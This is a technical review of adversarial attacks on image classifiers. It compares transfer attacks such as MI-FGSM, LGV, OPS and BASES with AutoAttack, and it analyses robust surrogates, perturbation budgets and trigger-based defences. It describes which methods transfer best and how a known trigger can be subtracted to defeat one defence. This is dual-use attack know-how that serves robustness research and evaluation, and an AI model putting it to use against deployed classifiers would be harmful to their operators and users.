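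Zhao and colleagues note that transfer attacks need larger perturbations than white-box attacks. This is an argument for the larger budget, because researchers cannot rank methods at a budget where all of them fail. But the larger budget weakens the claim that the change is invisible. Zhao and colleagues also found that all the transfer attacks they tested were easier to notice than ordinary PGD under the same limit, by wide and varying margins. Equal budgets do not guarantee equally visible changes, so a comparison that depends on stealth needs a separate measure of visibility.

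The budget also affects conclusions about why examples transfer. Djilani and colleagues review the experiments behind ten explanations of transferability and find that five used no defended target. Their protocol follows RobustBench, with 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255, and they repeat some tests at 16/255. The larger budget narrowed the gap between an undefended ResNet-50 and a robust one. Of the protocols described here, theirs comes closest to a sound comparison, though it compares individual transfer attacks with the full AutoAttack ensemble. Their results also show why the ceiling is needed, since most transfer attacks succeeded on only a few per cent of the images against robust models, while AutoAttack succeeded on far more.

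A researcher who wants results comparable with earlier transfer papers can keep the 16/255 budget and rerun the white-box attack at it. Running both attacks at 4/255 as well would allow comparison with RobustBench. Copying a defence's published white-box figure is riskier, because the original evaluation may have been weak. Zhao and colleagues suspect this of one defence that transfer attacks broke.

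### Estimating the risk from unknown surrogates

A company that tests its own model can run AutoAttack on it, but may also want to know what an outsider could achieve. That depends on which surrogate the outsider has, and nobody can test every possible surrogate. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing a small number of surrogates, some similar to the target and some different from it.

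Cox and Bunzel measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples from surrogates similar to the target are more likely to transfer, while those from dissimilar surrogates may expose weaknesses that the others miss. Cox and Bunzel suggest a score of at least about 0.55 for the similar group and at most about 0.35 for the dissimilar group. They call for more than two surrogates, with at least one from each group, and say that five or more may give better coverage. A regression on the results would then estimate the risk.

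The proposal addresses a real problem, because a single surrogate is a poor guide to what other attackers could do. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments showing that their estimates are accurate. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so both thresholds lie near the ends of the usual range and suitable surrogates may be hard to find. The minimum of three surrogates is also very few for a regression, since a straight line fitted to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating its error. A company could still underestimate the risk if all its surrogates were undefended and an attacker used a robust one.

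## How do transfer attacks compare with AutoAttack on robust models?

Transfer attacks succeed on fewer images than AutoAttack against robust image classifiers, and often on far fewer. In a comparison on nine robust ImageNet models, AutoAttack succeeded on 25% to 51% of the images, while transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates succeeded on fewer than 3%. Using robust surrogates made the transfer attacks several times more successful, but they still fell well short of AutoAttack.

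### From two leaderboards to one table

Mądry and colleagues kept two public leaderboards for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, one for white-box attacks and one for black-box attacks. We cannot tell from a single network whether the gap between the two kinds of attack is typical, and heavy use can make the network a less reliable test. According to Croce and colleagues, the best attack on this network in 2021 led the next best by only 0.03 percentage points. They suspect that some attacks had overfitted to it.

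In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran white-box, transfer and query attacks on the same eight CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. The study predates AutoAttack. Its white-box attacks were the one-step attack, two iterative attacks related to PGD, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The table gives accuracy under the strongest single attack of each kind.

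| Model | No attack | White-box | Transfer | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| Convex, trained for provable robustness | 66.3% | 32.9% | 55.3% | 33.1% |
| DeepDefense, regularised training | 79.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
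| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| RSE, random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 59.8% | 48.6% |
| ADP, an ensemble trained for diverse predictions | 94.1% | 12.2% | 70.4% | 2.4% |

Under transfer attacks, the ordinary network looks as robust as the two adversarially trained ones. All three keep about 70% accuracy, although white-box attacks reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Much of this is due to the choice of surrogate, since a robust surrogate works well against a robust target but does much less damage to an ordinary one. Dong and colleagues used the TRADES network to attack all the other models, and the network by Mądry and colleagues to attack TRADES, because examples from the remaining models rarely transferred to these two robust networks.

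On the network by Mądry and colleagues, the best white-box attack removed 39.0 points of accuracy and the best transfer attack removed 17.3, or 44% as much. The share for TRADES is 51%, but this overstates the transfer attack's relative strength. A query attack reduced TRADES's accuracy further than any of the white-box attacks did, so the white-box attacks had missed some adversarial examples. AutoAttack later reduced the same network's accuracy to 53.08%, which lowers the share to 45%.

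The query attacks, with up to 20,000 queries, came within 0.3 points of the white-box attacks or beat them on every model except RSE. RSE's outputs are random, which makes it hard to measure whether a change has helped. An attacker without the target's weights can therefore come close to a white-box result on many models if the target gives feedback.

Croce and colleagues criticise this benchmark for leaving out some of the best defences and attacks of the time. In a few cases its results also suggested more robustness than the defence's own paper had reported.

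### Fourteen attacks on nine robust ImageNet models

*RobustBlack*, by Djilani and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as the reference for attacks on nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with that benchmark's ImageNet images and budget of 4/255. The 14 attacks have different access to the target:

- Ten transfer attacks get no feedback from the target. MI-FGSM, for example, is an iterative gradient attack with momentum. GHOST randomly changes the surrogate's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, at each iteration. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the series of networks this produces.
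- Two query attacks use no surrogate and have 1,000 queries per image. The Square Attack sees the target's scores, and SignFlip sees only the predicted class.
- Two hybrid attacks use both surrogates and feedback. BASES changes the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble according to the target's responses. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on its surrogates, then uses queries to search for a generator input that fools the target.

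In the main comparison, all the surrogates had ordinary training. Against an undefended ResNet-50, LGV succeeded on 90.11% of the images, TREMBA on 89.56% and BASES on 81.08%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, their rates were 2.92%, 3.56% and 2.83%. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of the images against the same robust network, so the network was still vulnerable to small perturbations.

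The table covers all nine robust targets and gives the highest success rate that any transfer attack or any hybrid attack reached on each. The paper shows two of the Square Attack results only in a chart.

| Target | AutoAttack | Best transfer attack | Best hybrid attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 2.27% | 4.06% | 20.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 2.92% | 3.56% | 16.05% |
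| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 2.78% | 3.22% | 15.09% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.76% | 1.69% | 1.55% | chart only |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 1.04% | 1.38% | 8.90% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 0.91% | 1.14% | 8.71% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 1.14% | 1.26% | 8.65% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 1.07% | 1.47% | 8.56% |
| Ensemble of ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 25.48% | 2.65% | 4.77% | chart only |

The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. The ConvNeXt and Swin networks combined it with extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

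The best transfer attack reached 7% of AutoAttack's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 and 4% on Swin-L. These shares may be too high, because a changed prediction counts as a success even if the model was already wrong, and a few such changes noticeably raise a success rate of only 1% or 2%. The Square Attack reached about a third of AutoAttack's rate on both networks, with one fifth of the queries it has inside AutoAttack.

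Random variation in AutoAttack cannot explain gaps of this size. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on the same robust ResNet-18 and found an average robust accuracy of 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points.

Some figures in *RobustBlack* are inconsistent. LGV's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 is 2.92% in the tables that cover all the robust targets, but 1.33% in a table that compares this network with the undefended one. The 2.92% figure suits this comparison better because it appears beside AutoAttack's rate, though either figure leads to the same conclusion. It is less clear what the Square Attack's 79% success rate refers to. The paper gives it in one place as the rate at the larger budget of 16/255, and in another as the rate from which the attack drops to 16% on the defended network.

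Extra computation did not help much. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the computation for BASES and TREMBA on the robust ResNet-50, the attacks' success rates were 2.56% and 5.24%. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, running LGV for five times as many iterations raised its success rate only from 15.16% to 16.39%.

Raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255 on the same network increased the success rate of TREMBA, a hybrid attack, from 3.56% to 32.67%. The paper gives no AutoAttack result at 16/255, so it is unclear whether TREMBA came any closer to the worst case.

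### How much of the gap comes from the surrogate?

Djilani and colleagues tested how much the surrogate matters by keeping the attack algorithms the same and changing the surrogate's training. For attacks that need one surrogate, they used a WideResNet-101-2 with either ordinary or robust training. For BASES and TREMBA, the robust surrogates also included a Swin-B.

The table gives the results on Swin-L, where AutoAttack succeeded on 25.98% of the images.

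| Attack | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates | Robust-surrogate result as a share of AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.51% | 8.94% | 34% |
| GHOST | 0.53% | 8.16% | 31% |
| LGV | 1.10% | 1.57% | 6% |
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 1.25% | 4.40% | 17% |
| BASES (hybrid) | 1.26% | 12.55% | 48% |

Changing the surrogate affected success rates much more than changing the algorithm. With the ordinary surrogate, the pure transfer attacks all succeeded on between 0.18% and 1.22% of the images. With the robust surrogate, even MI-FGSM, one of the simplest, succeeded on almost 9%. A researcher who tested only ordinary surrogates would have underestimated MI-FGSM's success rate on Swin-L by a factor of 17.

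Using a robust surrogate closed about 30% of the gap between GHOST and AutoAttack. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from GHOST's algorithm and how much from differences between the surrogate and the target. Running GHOST directly on the target would help separate the two causes, because it would remove those differences.

The BASES result needs more caution because its surrogates included a smaller version of the target, from the same research group and trained in a similar way, and because BASES also uses feedback from the target. An attacker with a less similar surrogate might do worse. Even with these advantages, BASES reached less than half of AutoAttack's success rate.

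LGV hardly benefited from a robust surrogate because its extra training destroyed that robustness. Djilani and colleagues collected ten networks from this training and found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every one to zero. Ten GHOST networks made from the same surrogate kept an average accuracy of 51.54% under AutoAttack. An attack that modifies its surrogate can therefore undo the advantage of choosing a robust one, and Djilani and colleagues recommend checking the surrogate's robustness just before the attack.

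Robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points on average across the 11 attacks in this experiment and four robust targets. The paper's text describes increases of up to 15 times on the strongest models, but its tables contain larger ones. For example, GHOST's success rate on ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.48% to 9.23%, a factor of 19.

Robust surrogates lowered the success rate against the undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35.2 points. If these averages applied generally, an attacker limited to one kind of surrogate would expect to do better with a robust one only if the target were at least 84% likely to be robust. An attacker who can submit several images could try both kinds.

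Djilani and colleagues warn that publishing robust models gives attackers better surrogates. They examined the top 20 defences on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard and found that none of their developers had considered this risk. AutoAttack gives a useful upper limit for it. A company that relied on a transfer rate of 1% would have a false sense of security, but if it knew that AutoAttack succeeds on 26% of images, it should not be surprised when a better surrogate raises the transfer rate to 9%.

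### In which direction do examples transfer?

RobustBench's transfer study used ten-step PGD and a one-step attack to compute adversarial examples on some models, then tested them on others. Croce and colleagues report strong transfer between robust models, between ordinary models, and from ordinary models to robust ones, but poor transfer from robust models to ordinary ones.

Other studies support the last of these findings. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples from the robust TRADES network left the ordinary ResNet-56 with 70.3% accuracy. In *RobustBlack*, switching to a robust surrogate cut MI-FGSM's success rate on an undefended ResNet-50 from 51.62% to 15.96%. But LGV and TREMBA, which both include a training stage before the attack, still succeeded on 81.34% and 67.54% of the images.

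The evidence for strong transfer from ordinary to robust models is much weaker. In *RobustBlack*, nearly all the attacks that used ordinary surrogates succeeded on less than 5% of the images against robust targets. ImageNet's size and the smaller budget cannot fully explain this, because the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 are similar. Adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' network lowered the accuracy of the robust original by only 1.3 points. Dong and colleagues also found that examples made on ordinary models rarely transferred to their two adversarially trained networks.

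The difference could partly come from how transfer is measured. Robust models are often less accurate to begin with, so counting every error after the attack makes transfer to them look stronger. Whatever the reason, the word "strongly" in the RobustBench summary is not a safe basis for choosing an ordinary surrogate against a robust target.

Gradient similarity may explain the pattern in *RobustBlack*. Djilani and colleagues calculated the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each surrogate and each target for 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The gradients of robust targets matched those of robust surrogates better than those of ordinary surrogates, even when the robust surrogate's architecture and size were very different from the target's. For a robust target, robust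 training may therefore matter more in a surrogate than a similar architecture.

### Does AutoAttack rank models as transfer attacks do?

Evaluators who care mainly about transfer attacks could still use AutoAttack to choose between models if both kinds of attack ranked the models in the same order. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can roughly substitute for black-box robustness, but their data support this only for large differences in robustness.

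The nine robust targets form 36 pairs. For each pair, the table below shows whether LGV, with its ordinary surrogate, and AutoAttack both succeeded more often on the same one of the two models.

| Pair | Number of pairs | LGV and AutoAttack agree |
|---|---|---|
| A ResNet and one of the five other single networks | 15 | 15 |
| ViT-S and a ConvNeXt or Swin network | 4 | 4 |
| Two ResNets | 3 | 1 |
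| Two ConvNeXt or Swin networks | 6 | 1 |
| The ensemble and any single network | 8 | 2 |
| All pairs | 36 | 23 |

AutoAttack is a good guide to the difference between a network with standard adversarial training and one with a much better training recipe, but transfer results level off among the strongest networks. AutoAttack's success rate is 2.1 points lower on ConvNeXt-L than on the smaller ConvNeXt-B, while the success rate of LGV, a transfer attack, is 0.15 points higher.

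Much of the disagreement on the plateau is probably noise. LGV's rates on the four ConvNeXt and Swin networks range from 0.91% to 1.07%, a difference of eight images out of 5,000. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 1% is about 0.3 points. Any benefit from model size is therefore too small for the test to detect, but the results don't show that larger models are more vulnerable to transfer. Rates near 1% also leave little room for a larger model to improve.

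The Square Attack agrees with AutoAttack much better than LGV does, ranking the seven targets for which the paper lists Square results in exactly the same order. Some agreement is likely because Square is one of AutoAttack's components, but it also succeeds often enough on these models to reveal differences between them that LGV cannot.

The main exception is the MixedNUTS ensemble, which combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L. AutoAttack has its lowest success rate on this model, while BASES has its highest among the nine robust targets, at 4.77% of images compared with 2.36% on the far weaker ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary half shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates.

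Their results with robust surrogates fit this explanation. With these surrogates, MI-FGSM succeeds on 12.44% of the images against ResNet-18, 9.67% against ConvNeXt-L, 8.94% against Swin-L and 7.59% against the ensemble. The ensemble is now the hardest of the four to attack, as it is for AutoAttack. Because the reversal depends on the surrogate, AutoAttack does not overrate the ensemble against transfer attacks in general.

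Which model is easier to attack also depends on the budget. At 4/255, MI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate succeeds 2.03% of the time against the ensemble and 1.68% against the robust ResNet-50. At 16/255 the order reverses, with 6.23% against the ensemble and 11.24% against the ResNet-50. Swin-L is harder to attack than the ensemble at both budgets.

Models can also rank differently depending on how robustness is measured. RobustBench ranks Swin-L above the ensemble because Swin-L has higher accuracy under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack's success rate is slightly lower on the ensemble. The effect is larger in Dong and colleagues' results. Of the eight models they tested, the Convex model had the lowest accuracy under transfer attacks, at 55.3%, but it lost the fewest points because its accuracy before the attacks was only 66.3%.

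White-box rankings can also change with the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate under attack than the network by Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, which would also make a comparison with transfer attacks more informative.

All of this evidence concerns image classifiers. Djilani and colleagues did not test vision-language models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with text, because they consider research on making such models robust too immature for a benchmark.

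### Defences built only against transfer

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *PubDef* (2023) proposes a defence for users who can tolerate only a minimal loss. It focuses on transfer attacks from publicly available models, arguing that these are the most feasible attacks that the security of the surrounding system cannot prevent. For example, an operator can keep the weights secret and limit queries, but an attacker can still download a public model and use it as a surrogate.

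Defending only against transfer attacks is reasonable if they are the real threat. But good results against them do not imply white-box robustness, as some older defences show. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, accuracy with JPEG compression was 58.9% under transfer attacks and 3.1% under white-box attacks. For the ADP ensemble, the corresponding figures were 70.4% and 12.2%.

A more recent defence comes from Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*. They train a network f to classify an image correctly only when someone has added a fixed pattern τ, the trigger, to its pixel values. Without the trigger, the network should guess at random. The deployed model adds the trigger to every input automatically:

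$$f_t(x) = f(x + \tau).$$

Random guessing among C classes gives a cross-entropy loss of ln C. Adding the trigger lowers the loss from about ln C to about zero, so subtracting it quickly raises the loss again. An attack on a surrogate without the trigger is unlikely to move in that direction, which Yu and colleagues think is why transferred examples often fail.

They also derive a limit on the damage. Suppose each pixel value of the trigger has size ε_t and the loss changes linearly between x and x + τ. A perturbation with budget ε can then raise the average loss by at most

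$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_t}\log C.$$

With ten classes and a budget of 8/255, the limit is 2.30 for a trigger of size 8/255 and 0.29 for one of size 64/255, so a larger trigger should give more protection.

The proof multiplies one perturbation by the average gradient over all images, so it only covers a perturbation that is the same for every image. Real attacks compute a different perturbation for each image, and the average gradient does not limit how much those can raise the loss. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the defence than the theorem is.

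The results are averages over several surrogates and targets. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255. In the last column, the attacker has trained the surrogates with the same method as the defender. The learned version of the defence adjusts the trigger during training.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates trained like the target |
|---|---|---|---|
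| Undefended | 94.25% | 11.29% | 13.89% |
| Adversarial training | 83.31% | 82.19% | 61.88% |
| Fixed trigger of size 16/255 | 93.08% | 75.29% | 65.01% |
| Learned trigger | 91.93% | 85.49% | 59.56% |

The learned trigger does better than adversarial training against attacks from ordinary surrogates, and it loses less accuracy on unaltered images. It is also much faster to train, taking 0.86 hours for a ResNet-18 compared with 3.6 hours for adversarial training. When the attacker copies the training method, accuracy falls by another 26 points with the learned trigger and 20 points with adversarial training. Testing only against ordinary surrogates would therefore make both defences look much stronger than they are against a better-informed attacker.

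Yu and colleagues do not include AutoAttack in these comparisons, but the design has one white-box weakness. If the trigger is fixed and has size 8/255, an attacker who knows it can subtract it from the image within a budget of 8/255. When the model adds the trigger back, it gets the original image, on which it was trained to guess.

| Fixed trigger of size 8/255, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 93.62% |
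| PGD from ordinary surrogates | 69.62% |
| DI-FGSM, a stronger transfer attack, from ordinary surrogates | 52.89% |
| Subtracting the trigger | about 10%, if the model guesses as intended |

The same perturbation works on almost every image and requires no gradient calculation. Yu and colleagues found that the reversed trigger quickly lost its effect when they flipped part of the pattern, so the protection depends heavily on the attacker not knowing the trigger. Removing a larger trigger completely would exceed the budget, but a white-box attacker could still use the model's gradients. The training includes no adversarial examples to defend against such an attack.

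There is still a strong case for the defence when the weights are secret. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the model with a learned trigger kept 63.80% accuracy under PGD, even when the attacker's surrogates were trained the same way. The adversarially trained model reached only 57.29% with no attack.

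## Do stronger white-box attacks produce examples that transfer better?

Stronger white-box attacks often don't produce examples that transfer better. On ImageNet, AutoAttack fools an undefended surrogate on almost every image, but its examples transfer worse than those of much simpler attacks. An attack succeeds on the surrogate by exploiting that model's errors, which the target may not share.

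### Fitting the surrogate too closely

Suppose an attacker can change an image in one direction by up to 8, in units of 1/255. The surrogate mislabels the image once the change reaches 3, and the target once it reaches 5. FAB searches for the nearest mislabelled image, so it stops at just over 3, where the target still classifies the image correctly. Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss, so if the loss keeps rising up to the limit, it ends at 8, where both models mislabel the image.

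But raising the loss further does not always help. Suppose two models have the losses below, and each mislabels the image when its loss is above 1.

| Change to the image | −4 | −3 | −2 | +5 | +6 | +7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's loss | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Target's loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A simple search might climb the broad hill on the right and stop at +6, which fools both models. A more thorough search would find the spike at −3, which is the better white-box result because its loss on the surrogate is higher, but it has no effect on the target. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues compare computing the perturbation to training a model, and they compare trying it on the target to testing that model on new data.

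### An early test of Auto-PGD, FAB and the Square Attack

Bose and colleagues tried AutoAttack and its components as transfer attacks in 2020. They allowed ten times as many iterations or queries on the surrogate as the original papers did, but only one attempt per image on each target. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03125 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the targets' error rates.

| Attack run on the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
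|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Auto-PGD on DLR | 83.9% | 90.7% |
| FAB | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Square Attack | 60.9% | 21.9% |
| AutoAttack | 84.4% | 91.0% |
| Momentum (MI) | 93.7% | 99.9% |
| Momentum with random resizing (DI) | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| DI with a smoothed gradient (TID) | 92.8% | 19.7% |
| Skip Gradient Method | not applicable | 99.8% |

FAB had almost no effect. Its error rate of 10.4% is within the range for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper without an attack, which mislabelled between 6.8% and 13.1% of unaltered images. Bose and colleagues suggest that different networks learn similar decision boundaries, but that the boundaries differ enough to defeat an attack that makes the smallest possible change. They did not test this by measuring the boundaries.

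The choice of loss also mattered, though the experiment does not show why. Croce and Hein prefer DLR for white-box attacks, but examples made with cross-entropy transferred better, by 11.9 points on MNIST and 6.8 points on CIFAR-10.

AutoAttack transferred less well than one of its component attacks because it scores the worst case on the surrogate. For each image, it returns an example that fooled the surrogate, which may not be the one most likely to fool the target. It produces error rates within one percentage point of those from Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

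Bose and colleagues conclude that Auto-PGD transfers less well than methods designed for transfer. On CIFAR-10, three of the four such methods in the table transferred better than Auto-PGD, but TID transferred far worse. On MNIST, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy did about as well as the best of these methods.

These results are mainly of historical interest because they seem to measure transfer between two copies of one architecture, which is an easy test. The table's caption describes averages over architectures, but the text says that the attacker knew the target's architecture. The near-perfect CIFAR-10 rates fit the text better, since momentum examples from a WideResNet caused error rates of only 67.8% to 89.0% on other architectures.

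### What transfer methods change

Methods designed for transfer are meant to keep the search from relying on details of one model. Four common approaches change the gradient or the region where the search ends.

**Momentum.** MI-FGSM adds each new gradient to a running total and steps in the direction of the total's sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}.$$

Momentum tends to build up directions that help throughout the search and cancel out those that help at only one point. Auto-PGD uses momentum but carries over only a quarter of the previous move, so a move's influence falls to 1/64 within three steps.

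The DI method randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. A related method, TI, smooths the gradient with a fixed kernel, which approximates averaging the gradients of shifted copies.

In a ResNet, a skip connection adds each block's input to the output of its residual module, so the gradient can flow back either through the module or around it. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Skip Gradient Method, which multiplies the gradient by a factor γ each time it passes through a module. With γ = 0.5, a path through three modules keeps one eighth of its weight, while a path around all of them keeps its full weight.

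**Flatter regions.** An attack can look for a broad hill instead of a spike by maximising the lowest loss near the adversarial image:

$$\max_{x'} \min_{\|n\|_\infty \leq \epsilon_n} L\big(f(x'+n),\,y\big).$$

This is the RAP method. Searching one unit on either side in the example above, it would score the spike at 0.5 and the hill at 1.9, so it would select the hill. PGN instead penalises large gradients near the image. According to Zhang and colleagues, PGN can settle in a small flat area surrounded by sharp changes, which they call "deceptive flatness", so they combine PGN's criterion with RAP's.

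Changing the direction of the gradient can make a large difference to transfer, even when the rest of the attack stays the same. Wu and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on a DenseNet-201 at a budget of 16/255 and transferred the examples to an Inception-v3. The success rate rose from 36.0% with the ordinary gradient to 65.5% with their Skip Gradient Method.

In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), Wang, Mo and colleagues extended the method to vision transformers and other networks. With a ViT-B surrogate, it raised PGD's success rate against VGG-16 from 16.3% to 21.0%. They also warned against removing the residual modules' gradients completely, because the remaining gradient carries too little information about the image.

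An attack can transfer better than another while doing slightly worse on the surrogate. One example in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is GRA, which averages gradients at points around the image. GRA fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 97.5% of the images, slightly fewer than I-FGSM did, but it fooled a vision transformer on 46.3%, about six times as many as I-FGSM.

### AutoAttack and transfer methods on the same surrogate

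*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ran AutoAttack and a range of transfer methods on the same ResNet-50 surrogate, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives some of the success rates. OPS, one of the transfer methods, picks random transformations of the image at every iteration.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
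|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 99.5% | 34.0% | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.7% | 36.3% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 59.4% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| DI | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| PGN | 98.9% | 88.4% | 85.4% | 49.1% |
| OPS | 99.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 88.8% |

AutoAttack had the lowest success rate on all six targets in the full comparison. On an undefended surrogate, its first component, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, normally breaks almost every image, so few remain for the later components. The AutoAttack row is therefore probably close to the result for a single run of Auto-PGD. It gives no information about the DLR loss, so the 2020 comparison of the two losses has no modern counterpart on ImageNet.

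Results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable to AutoAttack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* compares AutoAttack with eight transfer methods, using budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points six of the nine attacks added to the targets' average error rate. For each dataset, the robust surrogate is the defended model with median robustness. Admix mixes small parts of other pictures into the image, and VNI-FGSM combines momentum with gradients from nearby points.

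| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate and targets | ImageNet, undefended surrogate and targets | CIFAR-10, robust surrogate and targets | ImageNet, robust surrogate and targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 90.59 | 27.01 | 12.77 | 4.75 |
| LGV | 92.45 | 38.91 | 6.37 | 2.54 |
| Admix | 90.28 | 46.87 | 15.56 | 7.61 |
| PGN | 89.42 | 41.44 | 16.02 | 7.66 |
| OPS | 81.61 | 43.74 | 10.12 | 6.77 |
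| VNI-FGSM | 79.57 | 33.94 | 17.19 | 8.07 |

With undefended surrogates, AutoAttack ranked second of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and seventh on ImageNet. It may have ranked higher on CIFAR-10 because the undefended networks there all came from one code repository, so their errors may be unusually similar. These rankings are not a strict comparison of algorithms, because some attacks used the surrogates from their original papers.

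Every attack used the same robust surrogates. AutoAttack ranked fourth on CIFAR-10, with about three quarters of the best method's effect, and fifth on ImageNet, with about three fifths. It may have done worse because it has no adversarial example to pass on when all its components fail on the surrogate, which happens often with a robust model. A transfer method can still submit its highest-loss image, which might fool a different target.

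### More iterations can make transfer worse

When Tao and colleagues transferred I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 37.1% with two iterations to 18.5% with ten and 15.5% with 20. Wang and colleagues also found that ten-step I-FGSM transferred worse than the one-step attack to all 12 of their other models and defences, although it was twice as successful on the surrogate.

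Overfitting is the usual explanation, but the size of the changes may also contribute. I-FGSM divides the budget into equal steps, which can cancel out. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, a pixel value that moves up six times and down four times ends only 3.2/255 from where it started. The one-step attack therefore tends to make larger changes under the same limit, which could explain some of its advantage.

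Tao and colleagues blame the fixed step size, which can make both I-FGSM and PGD overshoot or oscillate. Their fix prevents the effective step size for each pixel value from growing during the search. Adding it to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, but only from 12.5% to 13.4% on ViT-B. Adding it to another attack, MEF, lowered the ViT-B rate from 65.3% to 58.7%.

Shrinking the step size cannot be enough on its own to make examples transfer well, because Auto-PGD also does this when progress is poor, yet AutoAttack transferred worst in the same experiments. Unlike Auto-PGD, Tao and colleagues' method also adjusts each pixel value separately and has stronger momentum.

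Momentum reduces the loss of transferability from extra iterations but does not always prevent it. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) tested attacks on models that combine pictures and sound. I-FGSM examples transferred less well as the number of iterations rose, and MI-FGSM examples also did after enough iterations. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) limits three attacks, including MI-FGSM, to ten iterations because longer runs perform worse.

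A similar result comes from malware detection. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) transferred examples from a neural network surrogate to a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient to follow. It divided each attack's success rate on the target by its rate on the surrogate, and the one-step attack's average ratio was 19.4% higher than PGD's. However, a weak attack can still get a high ratio. An attack that succeeds on 10% of inputs on the surrogate and 8% on the target scores 0.8, the same as one that succeeds on 100% and 80%.

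The effect is not universal. Bose and colleagues found that most iterative attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 benefited from extra steps, so they used 100, often five to ten times the original number. None of these experiments varies the total number of Auto-PGD iterations, which also determines when the step size can fall. Anyone using Auto-PGD as a transfer baseline should therefore try several iteration counts.

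### What does beating Auto-PGD at transfer prove?

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, OPS succeeded on 98.0% of the images against VGG-16, and AutoAttack on 34.0%. This is good evidence that OPS examples transfer better from the surrogate used. It does not make OPS the stronger attack, because AutoAttack did not have access to VGG-16's gradients. With access, AutoAttack would probably have succeeded on nearly every image, as it did against the undefended ResNet-50.

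AutoAttack is also an easy baseline to beat on transfer. MI-FGSM, which only adds momentum to I-FGSM, beat AutoAttack by 25.4 points on VGG-16. A new transfer method's lead over Auto-PGD is weak evidence of its strength unless it also outperforms established transfer methods such as PGN and OPS.

Neither comparison measures the target's worst-case robustness, which would require a white-box attack on the target itself. Running AutoAttack on the ResNet-50 surrogate measures only the surrogate's robustness.

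## What does it mean when a transfer attack beats the white-box attack?

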